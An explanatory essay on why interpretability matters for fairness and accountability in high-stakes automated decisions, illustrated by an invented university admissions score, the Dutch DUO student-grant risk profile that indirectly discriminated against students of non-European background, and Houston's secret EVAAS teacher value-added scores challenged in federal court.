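# Why interpretability matters for fairness, accountability and trust in high-stakes automated decisions, with education as the main example

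## What it means to explain an automated decision

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand how a model turns its inputs into an output. It matters most when the output helps decide something important in a person's life, such as a university place, a benefit payment or bail. Sometimes an institution acts on a model's score directly, and sometimes an official sees the score and makes the final decision. Schools and universities use models to grade exams, flag students who may drop out and sort applications. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* that mistakes in education are serious because the learners are typically minors, the data record their behaviour in fine detail, and the results can change the course of their education.

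People who call for interpretability usually expect explanations to help find bias, make institutions answerable, show people what to change, or earn trust. Surveys of the field repeat these expectations. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists trust, fairness and accountability among the benefits. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 175 articles that link explanation to fairness. They found that many of the claims did not specify the kind of explanation, the kind of fairness, or who would benefit. An invented case helps to specify these.

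### A rejected applicant

A university scores its applicants on three inputs, each from 0 to 100: school grades, an admission test, and the school's record, which is the percentage of its former pupils who finished a degree. The university admits everyone whose overall score is at least 70.

score = 0.5 × grades + 0.3 × test + 0.2 × school record

One applicant has grades of 78 and a test result of 70, and her school's record is 40. Her score is 39 + 21 + 8 = 68, and the university turns her down.

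This formula is an interpretable model because a person can read its weights, follow them from input to output and redo the sum by hand. They can also see what it leaves out, such as an illness in the applicant's exam year. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, use the term simulatability for a person's ability to follow a model in this way, and illustrate it with a warning system that predicts exam failure from two measures of a student's knowledge. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that people can keep only about seven items in mind at once, so a readable model of tabular data is usually short.

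Now suppose the university buys its score from a company that keeps the formula secret, or trains a neural network with thousands of weights. Rudin calls both black boxes, the first because it is proprietary and the second because it is too complicated for anyone to understand. To find out why the applicant failed, someone now needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards to account for the output.

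A feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. Suppose the black box computes the same sum as before, so that the arithmetic is visible. The average applicant has grades of 74, a test result of 70 and a school record of 70, and scores 72. The rejected applicant scores 4 points lower. Her grades account for +2 points, her test for 0 and her school for −6. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, produce attributions like these for models that nobody can read. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the black box's behaviour near a single case, and SHAP averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could enter the calculation.

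A counterfactual explanation is a statement of which change in the inputs would have changed the output. With grades of 82 the applicant would have got in. A test result of 77 would also have done it, as would a school record of 50, though she can hardly change that one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the smallest such change. They hold the model f fixed and search for altered inputs x′ that minimise

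λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the person wanted, and d measures the distance between the altered inputs and the real inputs, x. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. The result depends heavily on the choice of d. When Wachter and colleagues used plain squared distance on data about law students, the search produced impossible grade averages, including one below zero. When they divided each input's change by how much that input typically varies, the search changed the test score and kept the grades the same.

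The same law-school data show how little one counterfactual may reveal. The network predicted first-year results from earlier grades, an entrance test and race. A white student with a test score of 18.3 would have needed 34.9 for an average prediction. A black student with 28.0 would have needed 33.5 and would also have had to be white. The white student's counterfactual does not show that the network uses race, and Wachter and colleagues warn against treating that omission as evidence that race was irrelevant. Similarly, if the university truthfully tells the rejected applicant only that grades of 82 would have been enough, she never learns that she lost six points because of her school.

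Researchers disagree about whether institutions need black boxes. Kieser and colleagues repeat the common view that simple models generally predict worse than complex ones. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth for tables of data with meaningful columns. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest. It uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest equally well. School records are mostly tables of this kind, so her argument applies to much of education, though less readily to essay marking.

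### One decision and the whole system

An explanation of a single decision can answer several questions. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) lists the ones that matter in law: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the result, and why two similar cases ended differently. The attribution answers the first question and the counterfactual answers the second. The third can be answered by comparing the applicant with another who has the same grades and test result but comes from a school with a record of 70. The second applicant scores 74 and gets in.

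That pair gives reason to suspect the system, but confirming the suspicion requires looking at many decisions. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, some kinds of discrimination appear only in aggregate figures, but those figures cannot establish who was to blame for a particular decision. Anyone judging a system therefore needs statistics about groups and has to choose which ones to use.

A system meets demographic parity if it gives an outcome to each group at the same rate, and error-rate parity if it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for each group. Each kind of mistake needs its own count because overall accuracy can hide it. In a hypothetical warning system that Kieser and colleagues describe, 93% of 1,000 predictions are right, yet the system misses 20 of the 50 students who go on to fail.

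Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a university. If admitted, 60 of the applicants in group A and 30 in group B would finish a degree. The university has 92 places and can divide them in two ways.

| Policy | Group | Admitted | Would finish, but rejected | Would not finish, but admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | A | 58 of 100 | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Equal error rates | B | 34 of 100 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
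| Equal admission rates | A | 46 of 100 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| Equal admission rates | B | 46 of 100 | 0 of 30 (0%) | 16 of 70 (23%) |

Equal error rates leave group B with far fewer places. Equal admission rates mean that the university rejects capable applicants only in group A and admits unprepared ones only in group B, and this happens even though the lower half of the table assumes perfect foresight about who will finish. Better prediction would not remove the conflict. If p is the share of a group who would finish, m the rate at which the university rejects such people and w the rate at which it admits the others, then

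admission rate = w + p(1 − m − w)

If two groups have the same m and w but different p, their admission rates must differ. The one exception is when m + w = 1, where people who would finish are just as likely to be admitted as people who would not, as in a lottery.

A university cannot use arithmetic alone to decide which measure it should prefer. The choice depends largely on why the groups differ, and Deck and colleagues criticise researchers who tacitly assume that such gaps reflect personal choices rather than injustice. Error-rate parity is also difficult to measure in admissions because the university never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

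### Who receives the explanation

People want explanations for different purposes. A developer wants to find faults in the model and can use a technical list of weights. An admissions officer needs to know when to set the score aside, which includes knowing what it omits. Rudin's example is again COMPAS, which does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges have to add that themselves, and she suspects that many do not know this. An auditor needs data on many decisions and on the groups people belong to. For the applicant, Wachter and colleagues name three aims: to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what would bring a better result next time.

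These purposes can conflict, because the institution usually chooses what to disclose. Deck and colleagues describe an experiment suggesting that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to reveal unfairness, since it draws the fewest complaints. For the university, that explanation would be the advice about grades.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the university adds a program to write its rejection letters, trained on letters that tutors wrote in earlier years. The applicant's letter gives a weak personal statement as the reason for her rejection. She finds this believable, but the score does not use the personal statement.

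The letter is plausible but unfaithful. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two and that the confusion is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may therefore be worse than an obviously poor one.

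A faithful explanation must do more than match the model's outputs. Rudin imagines a black box that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce nearly all of the predictions with the rule that black defendants will be re-arrested, yet misdescribe how the black box works. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica made this error when they built such a model of COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

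People also cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to accept the answers with highlighted words and would do well, even though the highlights had no connection with how the system reached its answers.

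Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They may delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes, or check that similar cases with similar outputs get similar explanations. Each test makes its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem because conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no post-hoc method to pass every test and prefer to assess how faithful an explanation is for particular models and cases.

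Rudin proposes using models that serve as their own explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking. They cite attention weights, a component of language models that researchers once took as a guide to what the model relied on but later came to doubt. The two positions are still close, because a model that is a three-term sum can be checked in a minute, and that is a large part of Rudin's case for using one.

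### Four arguments for explaining decisions

Each of the four hopes people attach to explanations rests on an argument with steps that can fail. All four arguments assume that the explanation is faithful, but each depends mostly on a further premise of its own.

Explanations are said to help find bias because a system that disadvantages a group does so through its inputs, and an explanation shows how much each input counted, so a reader can find the unfair one. This argument assumes that people can recognise unfairness from the inputs and their weights. Proxies, which are seemingly neutral inputs that correlate with a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, weaken this premise. The university's formula does not include ethnicity, but if pupils from one minority mostly attend schools with low records, the school record stands in for it. Deck and colleagues write that a low weight on the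 protected characteristic is neither necessary nor sufficient for parity between groups, and that LIME and SHAP do not account for correlations among inputs. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that an institution has to record ethnicity to detect proxies for it, so a university that deletes this data to be fair can no longer check for them.

Discussions of accountability usually start from a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, which *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) analyses element by element. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and see that consequences follow. The forum needs an explanation because it cannot judge conduct it cannot see, but an explanation makes a university answerable only if some forum, perhaps an appeals panel or a court, has the power to demand a correction. Without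 such a forum, an applicant may know exactly what went wrong and still lack contestability, the practical ability to check a decision and have it corrected. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) accordingly treats explanation as necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

Experience supports that caution. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems and found institutions denying responsibility, restricting who could challenge them and keeping their methods secret. When people in Idaho challenged cuts to their disability support, the state claimed that its budget formula was a trade secret. The claimants argued instead that they had no meaningful chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they secured a court-ordered replacement for the formula. The state had still not fully introduced it when Pi and colleagues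 wrote, fourteen years into the dispute. The cases come from public sources and favour disputes that attracted attention, so they are better evidence that institutions use these tactics than of how often they do.

Telling people what would have changed a decision gives them useful guidance only if someone can alter the factor in question and altering it improves the outcome the score stands for. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual describes only the model, and that one can state it without knowing what causes what in the world. If the applicant hires a tutor and raises her test result to 77, she will get in, provided that the university has not changed its formula in the meantime, but the tutoring may not make her more likely to finish a degree. For a system meant to help students, the effect on the outcome matters more than the effect on the score, since a school gains nothing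 by lowering a pupil's predicted risk of dropping out if the pupil drops out anyway.

People most often say they hope explanations will increase trust. Kieser and colleagues report that the scientific literature frequently calls explainability a prerequisite for trust, and add that better explanations encourage wider adoption. The reasoning is that people distrust what they cannot understand, so helping them understand it will make them trust it. This may be correct as a prediction about attitudes, but it is a reason to explain decisions only if explanations raise trust in systems that deserve it and lower trust in systems that do not. Deck and colleagues give reason to doubt that they do, citing research in which explanations increased trust even though the scenario had led participants to expect an unfair model.

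A person's trust in a system can also differ from their reliance on it. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person follows the system's advice or overrides it. An admissions officer may tell a researcher that she distrusts the score and still reject everyone below 70, because overriding it means extra paperwork. The university should want appropriate reliance from her, which means following the score when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

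## How a simple Dutch rule for checking student grants discriminated

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch government used a points table to choose students for fraud checks. The table fits on a page, contains nothing about ethnicity, and requires only multiplication to apply. Yet in 2014 it put students with a non-European background in the high-risk categories about twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Reading even a model this simple was not enough to find the bias, and nobody could establish it until statisticians supplied figures on students' origins ten years later.

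The Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the agency that pays Dutch student grants, used the table to help decide where to send inspectors. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and some claimed it without living at the address they had given.

### From three facts to a home visit

The score depended on a student's type of education, age, and distance from their parents' address. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, reproduce the points and the formula:

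risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 is a factor for the type of education: 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R2 is a number of points for the combination of age and distance. R3 adds up to 30 points for some students over 20 whose age differs between official records. It does not affect students aged 15 to 18, whose scores include these:

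| Distance to parents | Points (R2) | Score, lowest vocational levels | Score, university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode | 120 | 144 | 96 |
| Up to 1 km | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| 2 to 5 km | 85 | 102 | 68 |
| 10 to 20 km | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 to 500 km | 20 | 24 | 16 |

An 18-year-old student at the lowest vocational level who lives 800 metres from her parents scores 1.2 × 100 = 120. Another 18-year-old, who attends a university 60 km from home, scores 0.8 × 20 = 16. DUO treated scores of 80 or more as very high risk and scores from 60 to 79 as high risk, with three categories below those. The first student is therefore rated "very high" risk and the second "very low".

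It is also easy to see that distance from the parents matters most. If the first student had gone to university but stayed near her parents, she would have scored 80, which is still very high. If she had kept her vocational course but moved 60 km away, she would have scored 24, which is low. If DUO did not know how far a student lived from their parents, the student scored zero and went into a sixth category, "unknown".

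DUO employees used the scores to help choose which students would be visited. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024), a report DUO commissioned from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms, describes the process. An employee received a list of the students in a region, with their scores, names, addresses and dates of birth. The employee removed some of them, such as couples, single parents and residents of student houses, then worked down the list from high scores to low and chose whom an outside firm would visit. Employees could depart from this order if a living situation looked unusual, for example if a young student was staying with relatives.

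Staff choosing whom to visit were also instructed to pick out students registered close to their parents, so distance counted twice, first in the score and then in the selection. In 2014, students in the same postcode as their parents had scores 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to be visited.

DUO and local investigators drew up the criteria around 2010, largely from experience and common sense. They set the weights using data on 934 students, and the surviving documents do not show how they chose them. Algorithm Audit warns of a feedback loop. If the 934 included too many students from groups that investigators already suspected, those groups would get higher weights and then more checks.

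### How the bias came to light

After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which another discriminatory algorithm had played a part, DUO examined whether its own risk profile discriminated directly and concluded that it did not. This was correct for ethnicity, which the rule did not use. But DUO does not seem to have considered indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion puts one group at a disproportionate disadvantage.

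In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported, using information from lawyers, that 367 of 376 clients whom DUO had accused of misusing the grant had a migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born abroad. Students who hire lawyers are not a random sample of those accused, and the count could not separate the effect of the score from that of the employees or inspectors. The education minister immediately stopped the selection process and ordered an outside investigation.

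The investigators had no data on students' origins because DUO did not hold any. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) notes that the evidence at this stage rested on surnames and estimates. The accounting firm PwC used neighbourhood statistics instead. *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, the education ministry's letter to parliament, quotes PwC's conclusion that applicants from neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background had probably faced more checks than their risk profile would predict. Based on this finding, the minister acknowledged indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024 and apologised.

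Algorithm Audit considered neighbourhood figures too unreliable to use, because students live differently from the people around them. Its first report therefore drew no conclusion about migration background.

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the missing data in May 2024. It linked DUO's records to its own data on where students and their parents were born, and returned only group totals rounded to the nearest ten, so the auditors never learned any individual's origin. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses these totals to follow students who held grants in 2014 through the checking process.

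| Group in 2014 | Students | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| All grant holders | 248,650 | 22% |
| High or very high risk score | 42,800 | 36% |
| Chosen for a check | 2,810 | 63% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 46% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86% |

Both the score and the employees' choices raised the share of checks that went to students with a non-European background. These students were 6.2 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be chosen for a check and 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong.

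The last two rows imply that inspectors found misuse in about 60% of their visits to students with a non-European background and about 17% of their visits to other students, a difference that a defender of DUO could cite. Algorithm Audit attributes the many findings largely to excessive checking, but that does not explain why a visit to one group led to a finding more often. The difference could reflect students' behaviour or how inspectors judged what they saw. The auditors could not examine the visits for bias, and DUO's random samples were too small to compare misuse between the groups.

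### Looking for bias without data on origin

Many organisations cannot obtain data like these, partly because data protection law restricts the use of ethnicity data. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work at Algorithm Audit, used the DUO case to test an alternative, a tool that uses only a system's inputs and outputs to search for groups that the system treats differently.

The method begins with all students in one cluster. In each round it takes the cluster in which outcomes vary most, here meaning one where the rule flagged some students as high risk but not others. It splits that cluster into two groups, each made up of students with similar characteristics, and keeps the split if both groups are large enough. A method that searches for differences will find some by chance, so the researchers formed the clusters from 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other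 20%.

The analysis measured demographic parity by comparing how often the rule flagged each group. Comparing error rates was not practical because DUO had established whether the grant was justified only for the 3,179 students it had reviewed by hand.

The researchers left out the 34,050 students in the "unknown" category, and the tool divided the rest into three clusters. To compare the clusters with the known bias, the researchers estimated the share of students with a non-European background in each one. They did this by taking a weighted average of the shares Statistics Netherlands had supplied for each combination of education, age and distance.

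| Cluster (2014) | Students | Typical members | Flagged as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | University students, far from parents | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | Mostly higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | More often vocational, close to parents | 50% | 41% |

The pattern held in 2019, when the tool found two clusters. In one, 46% of students were flagged and the estimated non-European share was 36%. In the other, the figures were 17% and 14%.

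We can roughly estimate the disparity from the 2014 figures if we assume, for illustration, that the rule flagged students of every background at the same rate within each cluster. Among students with a non-European background, it would then flag 7,200 of about 14,400 in cluster 3, 4,000 of 20,900 in cluster 2, and 170 of 5,600 in cluster 1. That is about 11,300 of 40,900, or 28%, compared with 31,300 of 173,700, or 18%, for everyone else.

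The measured gap was wider. The rule flagged about 37% of scored students with a non-European background and 16% of the others, according to the counts in Algorithm Audit's addendum. The clusters are broad, and even within them, students with a non-European background more often had the combinations of education, age and distance that received high scores.

The size of the gap also depends on which students are counted. With the "unknown" category included, the 2014 rates fall to 28% and 14%. In 2019 this choice reversed the result. Most grant holders that year were vocational students, and many with a non-European background had parents whose address DUO did not know. Across all grant holders, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be in a high-risk category. But among students who had a score, the counts put 48% of those with a non-European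 background in a high-risk category, compared with 34% of the others. An auditor who tested demographic parity on all 2019 grant holders could have cleared the rule, although students with a non-European background were 3.6 times as likely to be chosen for a check.

The clustering tool added less here than the match between flags and students' origins might suggest. It grouped students by the same three inputs that the rule used, so it mostly reproduced a pattern already visible in the points table, where vocational students who live near their parents score high. The 41% figure came from Statistics Netherlands. Without that figure, someone would have had to look at cluster 3 and suspect that it contained many students from migrant families.

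Holstege and colleagues accept that their tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination and offer it as a starting point for experts. The clusters it finds also change with its settings. In an earlier run on the same students, the most-flagged cluster Algorithm Audit found had 27,196 people, all in the higher levels of vocational education. The tool would probably be more useful for a black-box model, where nobody can tell from the model itself who gets a high score.

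### What readability contributed

A well-informed reader might have been suspicious of the distance points, because children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents, on average, than children without a migration background (Ministerie van OCW, 2024). But the reader could not have known from this how large the effect was, or whether another input cancelled it out.

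Level of education and distance from the parents' home both acted as proxies for a non-European background. In 2014, about 63% of grant holders at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. The share was 42% among students living within a kilometre of their parents but in a different postcode, and 11% among those more than 50 km away. Someone reading the rule would have had to know about these differences to see that it could discriminate.

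Age worked in the opposite direction, because the rule gave older students fewer points and grant holders aged 25 and over were the most likely of any age group to have a non-European background. Removing age might therefore have widened the gap, and nobody could have worked out the combined effect from the table alone.

Accounts differ on whether anyone warned DUO that its three criteria might be biased. The criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court rulings, but Algorithm Audit found no evidence of such warnings from politicians, journalists or lawyers. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* reports several credible warnings between 2010 and 2023, some from lawyers and some from DUO's own employees, which the agency did not investigate properly. The Ministerie van OCW also concedes that it and DUO did too little about earlier signals. Algorithm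 Audit worked mainly from documents that DUO supplied and could not tell whether they were complete, so its failure to find warnings is weak evidence that there were none.

Public criteria were of limited use to an accused student. Amnesty International found that a lack of transparency about the profiling made it hard for students and their lawyers to contest decisions or rule out discrimination. Even a student who could calculate her own score could not have known how other groups scored.

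DUO upheld objections equally often whatever a student's origin, so a review of the objection procedure alone would not have exposed the problem either. Yet in the four years that Algorithm Audit examined, between 79% and 85% of the students who objected had a non-European background.

The rule's readability became much more useful once the audit began, because the auditors could test each criterion separately. Under European law, indirect discrimination can be justified if a measure has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it, so the auditors had to ask whether each criterion predicted misuse. DUO had checked random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, regardless of their scores. Algorithm Audit found no reliable link between age and misuse in these samples. Type of education was linked to misuse in 2014 but not in 2017, while some distance bands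 were consistently linked to it.

The government then conceded, in written answers to the Tweede Kamer (the lower house of parliament), that type of education had not been a justified criterion. If the rule had been a black box, the auditors could still have measured the disparity between groups, but they would have needed post-hoc explanations to identify which inputs caused it, and some assurance that those explanations were faithful.

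Employees' manual selection of students widened the disparity considerably. The auditors could measure this effect but could not establish its cause, whereas for the score they could name the two inputs that caused the disparity. Employees had no uniform procedure for choosing students, and Algorithm Audit found it difficult to reconstruct what they had done. Employees could also see students' names, which created a risk of unconscious bias. The investigation found no sign of prejudice in individual officials, and the working instructions may have been responsible, for instance by exempting student houses from visits.

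### Repayments and the case for random checks

On 29 October 2024 the district court of Overijssel ruled on one student's appeal. According to the Ministerie van OCW, it held that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully because the selection process discriminated indirectly. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled DUO's decision. Amnesty International notes that courts hearing such appeals before this ruling had apparently not looked into the risk profile or possible discrimination.

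In November, the Dutch data protection authority found DUO's use of the algorithm discriminatory and therefore unlawful, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) adds that DUO had no objective justification for its criteria and had failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked. Amnesty International agreed with the outcome but thought the analysis incomplete. It argues that the rule also discriminated by social and economic position, because it automatically gave vocational students higher scores.

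That month the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the selection process since 2012. It expected this to affect about 10,000 students and set aside 61 million euros, 47 million for the reversals and 14 million for administration. Ministerie van OCW acknowledges that some of the money will go to people who deliberately misused the grant, because the evidence against them is just as unlawful. Only about 80 cases were still before the courts or awaiting a ruling, so most of the students affected will benefit without having won an appeal. DUO made the first repayments in September 2025, according to Ministerie van OCW.

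DUO has selected students for checks at random since June 2023. A state commission on discrimination and racism wants the whole government to do the same. Cursor's *State Commission* reports that the commission's final report, published in 2026, calls for an end to data-driven profiling in public services. It recommends random checks or checking everyone, partly because these methods are easier to explain and carry less risk of discrimination. An agency that still wants to use profiling should first show that it is necessary and proportionate.

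Random checks find misuse less often than targeted ones. According to DUO figures reported by Algorithm Audit, random checks found misuse in 3.6% of cases in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017, while the selection process found it in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. At those rates, finding one case takes about 27 random checks or about three targeted ones. The targeted rates reflect both the score and employees' choices, so they do not measure how well the points table would have performed by itself.

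The ministry still plans to target checks, and DUO is developing a new system for this. Cursor reports that the education minister has promised that independent experts will review the system before DUO uses it. Ministerie van OCW has also promised to test the proposed criteria for correlation with migration background and other characteristics. Algorithm Audit found no record that DUO ran such a test when it designed the old rule.

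## Why Houston teachers could not check the scores used to judge them

Between 2011 and 2015, the school district in Houston, Texas, judged teachers with scores that neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate, unlike the Dutch points table, which was simple enough to apply by hand. The teachers' union sued, and the dispute was largely about whether a description of the method was enough for teachers to contest their scores.

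### From test results to a rating

A value-added score is a statistical estimate of how much better or worse a teacher's students did than their earlier test results predicted. Houston's scores came from the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which the software company SAS sells to states and school districts. According to *Understanding Value-Added Analysis* (2012), a Houston Independent School District guide for teachers, the district had used value-added data for bonuses since 2007. It added the scores to formal appraisals in the 2011–12 school year.

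SAS has published the general method. For subjects that students are tested on every year, it first converts each test score to a position among all students in the state. In one example, 43.5% of students scored below 425 and 3.4% scored exactly 425. Counting half of the students who scored 425 as below it puts that score at the 45.2nd percentile. SAS converts this to 47.45 on a scale where the average is 50 and a 10-point difference means the same at every point on the scale. A student who keeps the same position from one year to the next has a gain of zero, which means the student made average progress, not that they learned nothing.

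Missing scores can distort the average gain. SAS gives the example of ten students with an average gain of 5.80 points. If two have no score for the second year and two others have none for the first, averaging the six remaining gains gives 3.97, while subtracting the first year's average from the second's gives 9.57. EVAAS uses the correlation between the two years to estimate what the averages would be if no scores were missing, which gives a gain of about 5.8.

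The model then divides students' results among the people who taught them:

score = average for the subject, grade and year + effects of current and earlier teachers + unexplained remainder

Each teacher's effect counts in proportion to their share of the student's lessons. EVAAS also treats every teacher as average until the data indicate otherwise, a technique called shrinkage. Suppose a teacher's n students lose an average of 7.2 points relative to the state. Suppose too that teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that students' gains vary around their own teacher's average with a standard deviation of 15. In a simplified version of the model that covers a single year,

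k = 25 / (25 + 225/n)

estimate = −7.2 × k

standard error = 5 × √(1 − k)

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. Dividing the estimate by it gives an index, which determines the teacher's rating.

| Students | Estimate | Standard error | Index | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3.15 | 3.75 | −0.84 | No detectable difference |
| 15 | −4.50 | 3.06 | −1.47 | Below |
| 25 | −5.29 | 2.57 | −2.06 | Well below |

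The same average loss leads to three different ratings because a larger class provides more evidence. Houston required at least seven students for a report, and the standard errors here are within the range of 1 to 4 given in *EVAAS Value-Added System* (2014), Houston ISD's reply to its critics.

Suppose the district had recorded one of the 25 students' scores 10 points too low. Correcting the mistake would reduce the average loss to 6.8 points and raise the index from −2.06 to −1.94, so the teacher's rating would rise to "below".

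### How scores entered decisions about dismissal

In Houston, a change that small could decide whether the district wanted to keep a teacher. In 2012 the district made low value-added growth a ground for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of its ineffective teachers, defined as those with an index of −2.00 or lower. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas set out these policies in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). Student performance, which included the value-added score, made up 50% of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15. The district judged principals partly on progress towards the retention goal, but fell far short. In three successive years, 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of the teachers it considered ineffective left.

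Houston ISD said the scores were never the sole reason for ending a contract, but the court thought the record indicated otherwise. The district had sent four teachers letters recommending their termination for lack of student progress or low value-added growth. The union's president identified twelve members, including two of those four, whose contracts had ended because of low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to another post without going through termination proceedings, so none of them challenged the score at a hearing.

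### What the court decided

The union and several teachers relied mainly on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law. A teacher's right to remain employed under a contract counts as property, so before ending the contract, a district must give its reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any error.

The district asked for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. On 4 May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith denied the request on this claim. His ruling was not a final verdict, but he concluded that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

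Teachers received an overview of value-added measurement, a general description of EVAAS and instructions for reading their reports. They also got a list of the students linked to them, with the share of each student's teaching attributed to them. SAS treated the source code, decision rules and other details as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district. The district did not check the scores or hire anyone else to do so. It conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

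A teacher who found a mistake could not expect a prompt correction. The district explained that changing one teacher's information meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change all the other teachers' reports. For example, if SAS corrects a student's fourth-grade score upwards, the same fifth-grade result represents less progress, which can lower the fifth-grade teacher's estimate. The correction also shifts the averages EVAAS uses to compare everyone else. The court concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

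Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case in which the agency had dismissed two air traffic controllers after laboratory tests found cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. The appeals court overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had questioned its director.

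The Houston district made three replies:

- **Trade secrecy.** It argued that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by forcing it to disclose its secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep them, but held that the district would then have to give up its policy of basing such decisions on secret algorithms. European law takes a different approach, under which a court or regulator can examine the secret and decide how much to disclose.
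- **Precision.** It argued that teachers had no right to replicate scores down to the last decimal. Smith answered that an error of one hundredth of a point could change a rating.
- **Other evidence.** It said a hearing officer could give the score little weight. Smith found this impossible to believe of a district that used the same score to decide who was ineffective.

The teachers lost their other three claims. They had argued that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, but the law lets governments use imprecise measures, and the teachers' own expert accepted that EVAAS scores correlate with teachers' effects on test results. Their claim that the system was too vague failed because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over low scores. They also alleged that supervisors had to adjust classroom observation ratings to agree with EVAAS scores. The district denied this,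 and Smith held that such a practice would not violate the right to equal protection.

The two sides settled that October (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the American Federation of Teachers' statement *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge. It also agreed to set up a panel on teacher appraisal and pay $237,000 in legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The settlement left open whether a trial or an appeal would have confirmed Smith's reasoning, and his ruling does not bind other courts.

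### What a teacher needs to contest a score

To contest a score, a person needs the data, the method and someone able to correct a mistake. The teacher of the invented class of 25 would need the recorded test results to notice the wrong one. She would need the method to tell whether the error affected her rating, since a correction of that size would not change the rating of a teacher whose index was −0.5. She would then need someone to rerun the analysis and replace her rating. Even a clear general description of EVAAS gives her none of these.

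A general description of the method can leave out or blur some of the choices behind it. Houston ISD told teachers that their index compared their students' progress with the district's, but the court understood the comparison to be with the state average. In 2012 the district also changed the standard for measuring schools' growth and expected this to produce far more low ratings, even at schools where teaching had not changed much.

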